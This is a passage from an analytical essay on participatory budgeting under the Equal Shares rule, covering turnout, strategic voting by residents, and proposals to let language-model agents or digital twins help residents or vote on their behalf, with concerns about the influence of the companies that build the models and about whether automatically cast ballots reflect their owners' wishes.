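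Turnout is low as well. Kraków's 2025 vote drew 84,842 people, or 12%, up from 10% the year before. In Aarau, 1,330 of the voters lived in the city, about 6% of its population. In the Aarau survey, non-voters most often cited lack of time. Equal Shares divides the budget only among those who vote, so they also control the part that non-voters would have had.

Some groups find it much easier than others to get their supporters to vote. An interviewee in Democracy Technologies complains that a school that wants a playground will mobilise parents and beat any ordinary neighbourhood project. Equal Shares limits this advantage, since 200 parents among 1,000 voters control only a fifth of the money. The Polish study of green budgets praises Wieliczka's counting method for limiting capture by elites in this way. But the parents still have more say over the budget than 200 neighbours who didn't vote.

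Voters can also try to game the rule. Suppose one of the six voters in the original example with A, B and D also wants a €10,000 mural that nobody else supports. If she votes for everything she likes, she pays €8,333 towards A, and the mural loses even after the program raises the shares. If she votes only for the mural, the other five can still just afford A, at €10,000 each. She then gets both A and the mural, and the others cover her share of A. If all six did this with murals of their own, nobody would vote for A and it would lose.

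To do this reliably, she would need to know roughly how the others would vote, which is difficult among thousands of people. Aarau required each voter to support at least three projects, which would rule out her ballot but not subtler versions of the same trick. Vote counting has similar problems, because a large group can agree on a list and take the whole budget.

### Letting a language model vote

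Most residents don't vote, and many who do can't study 64 projects, so researchers have suggested several ways for language models to help. The most modest is help with writing. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes an AI tool that would help residents develop projects together and understand those on the ballot. A resident who dislikes a draft can rewrite it, so she gives up very little power. The tool has more influence when it explains the ballot, because someone who reads only its summary of a project won't know what the summary left out. The project's proposers could catch errors if they saw the summary before the vote.

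AI can also mediate between people who are discussing a decision. *Habermolt* (2026) calls this the most developed use of AI in deliberation, but notes that it still depends on how much time people have. Its public platform gives each participant an agent that starts from that person's views and deliberates when they can't be there. A town could use similar agents to discuss proposals before a vote, although the platform isn't meant for dividing budgets.

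Other proposals would let the agent vote. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) imagines that every citizen has an AI agent that votes on each proposed law according to its owner's preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter based on a 2024 paper by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, explores "digital twins", language models trained to represent individual voters. It compares their accuracy with that of a crude assumption that people on the left or right want everything in the programme of the candidate on their side. A twin could be more accurate than that assumption and still not be accurate enough to spend someone's share of a budget.

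The most relevant evidence comes from simulations summarised in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025). Researchers created more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how absent voters would have voted, and tested them in 363 scenarios based on participatory budgets and national elections. Errors in these estimates could considerably change who won under vote counting, but had little effect under proportional methods such as Equal Shares. The personas also stood in better for people likely to abstain than for voters in general.

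This gives some support for using a proportional rule if AI delegates will be used anyway, but much weaker support for using delegates at all. The researchers built the personas from profiles of real voters, and people who never vote may want different things. A stable list of winners also doesn't mean absent residents had any part in choosing it. Pournaras himself concludes that participation is irreplaceable.

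Aarau had 14,310 eligible voters, so if an agent had voted for everyone who stayed at home, agents would have held roughly 88% of the shares. People's mistakes and whims partly cancel out across a town, but agents that run on the same model may all favor the same projects. A company that made its model slightly more likely to vote for tree planting could then redirect much of the budget without changing the counting program. The residents who voted themselves would still control their 12% under Equal Shares, but under vote counting the agents could outvote them on everything.

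Repeating the count would show whether the program had counted the agents' ballots correctly, but not whether those ballots reflected what their owners wanted. Only the owners can judge that, so a town could require each of them to approve their ballot before it counts. The agent would then only be making a recommendation. If ballots were instead cast automatically unless their owners objected, many more people would appear to take part, but those with no time to vote would rarely have time to check their ballots either.
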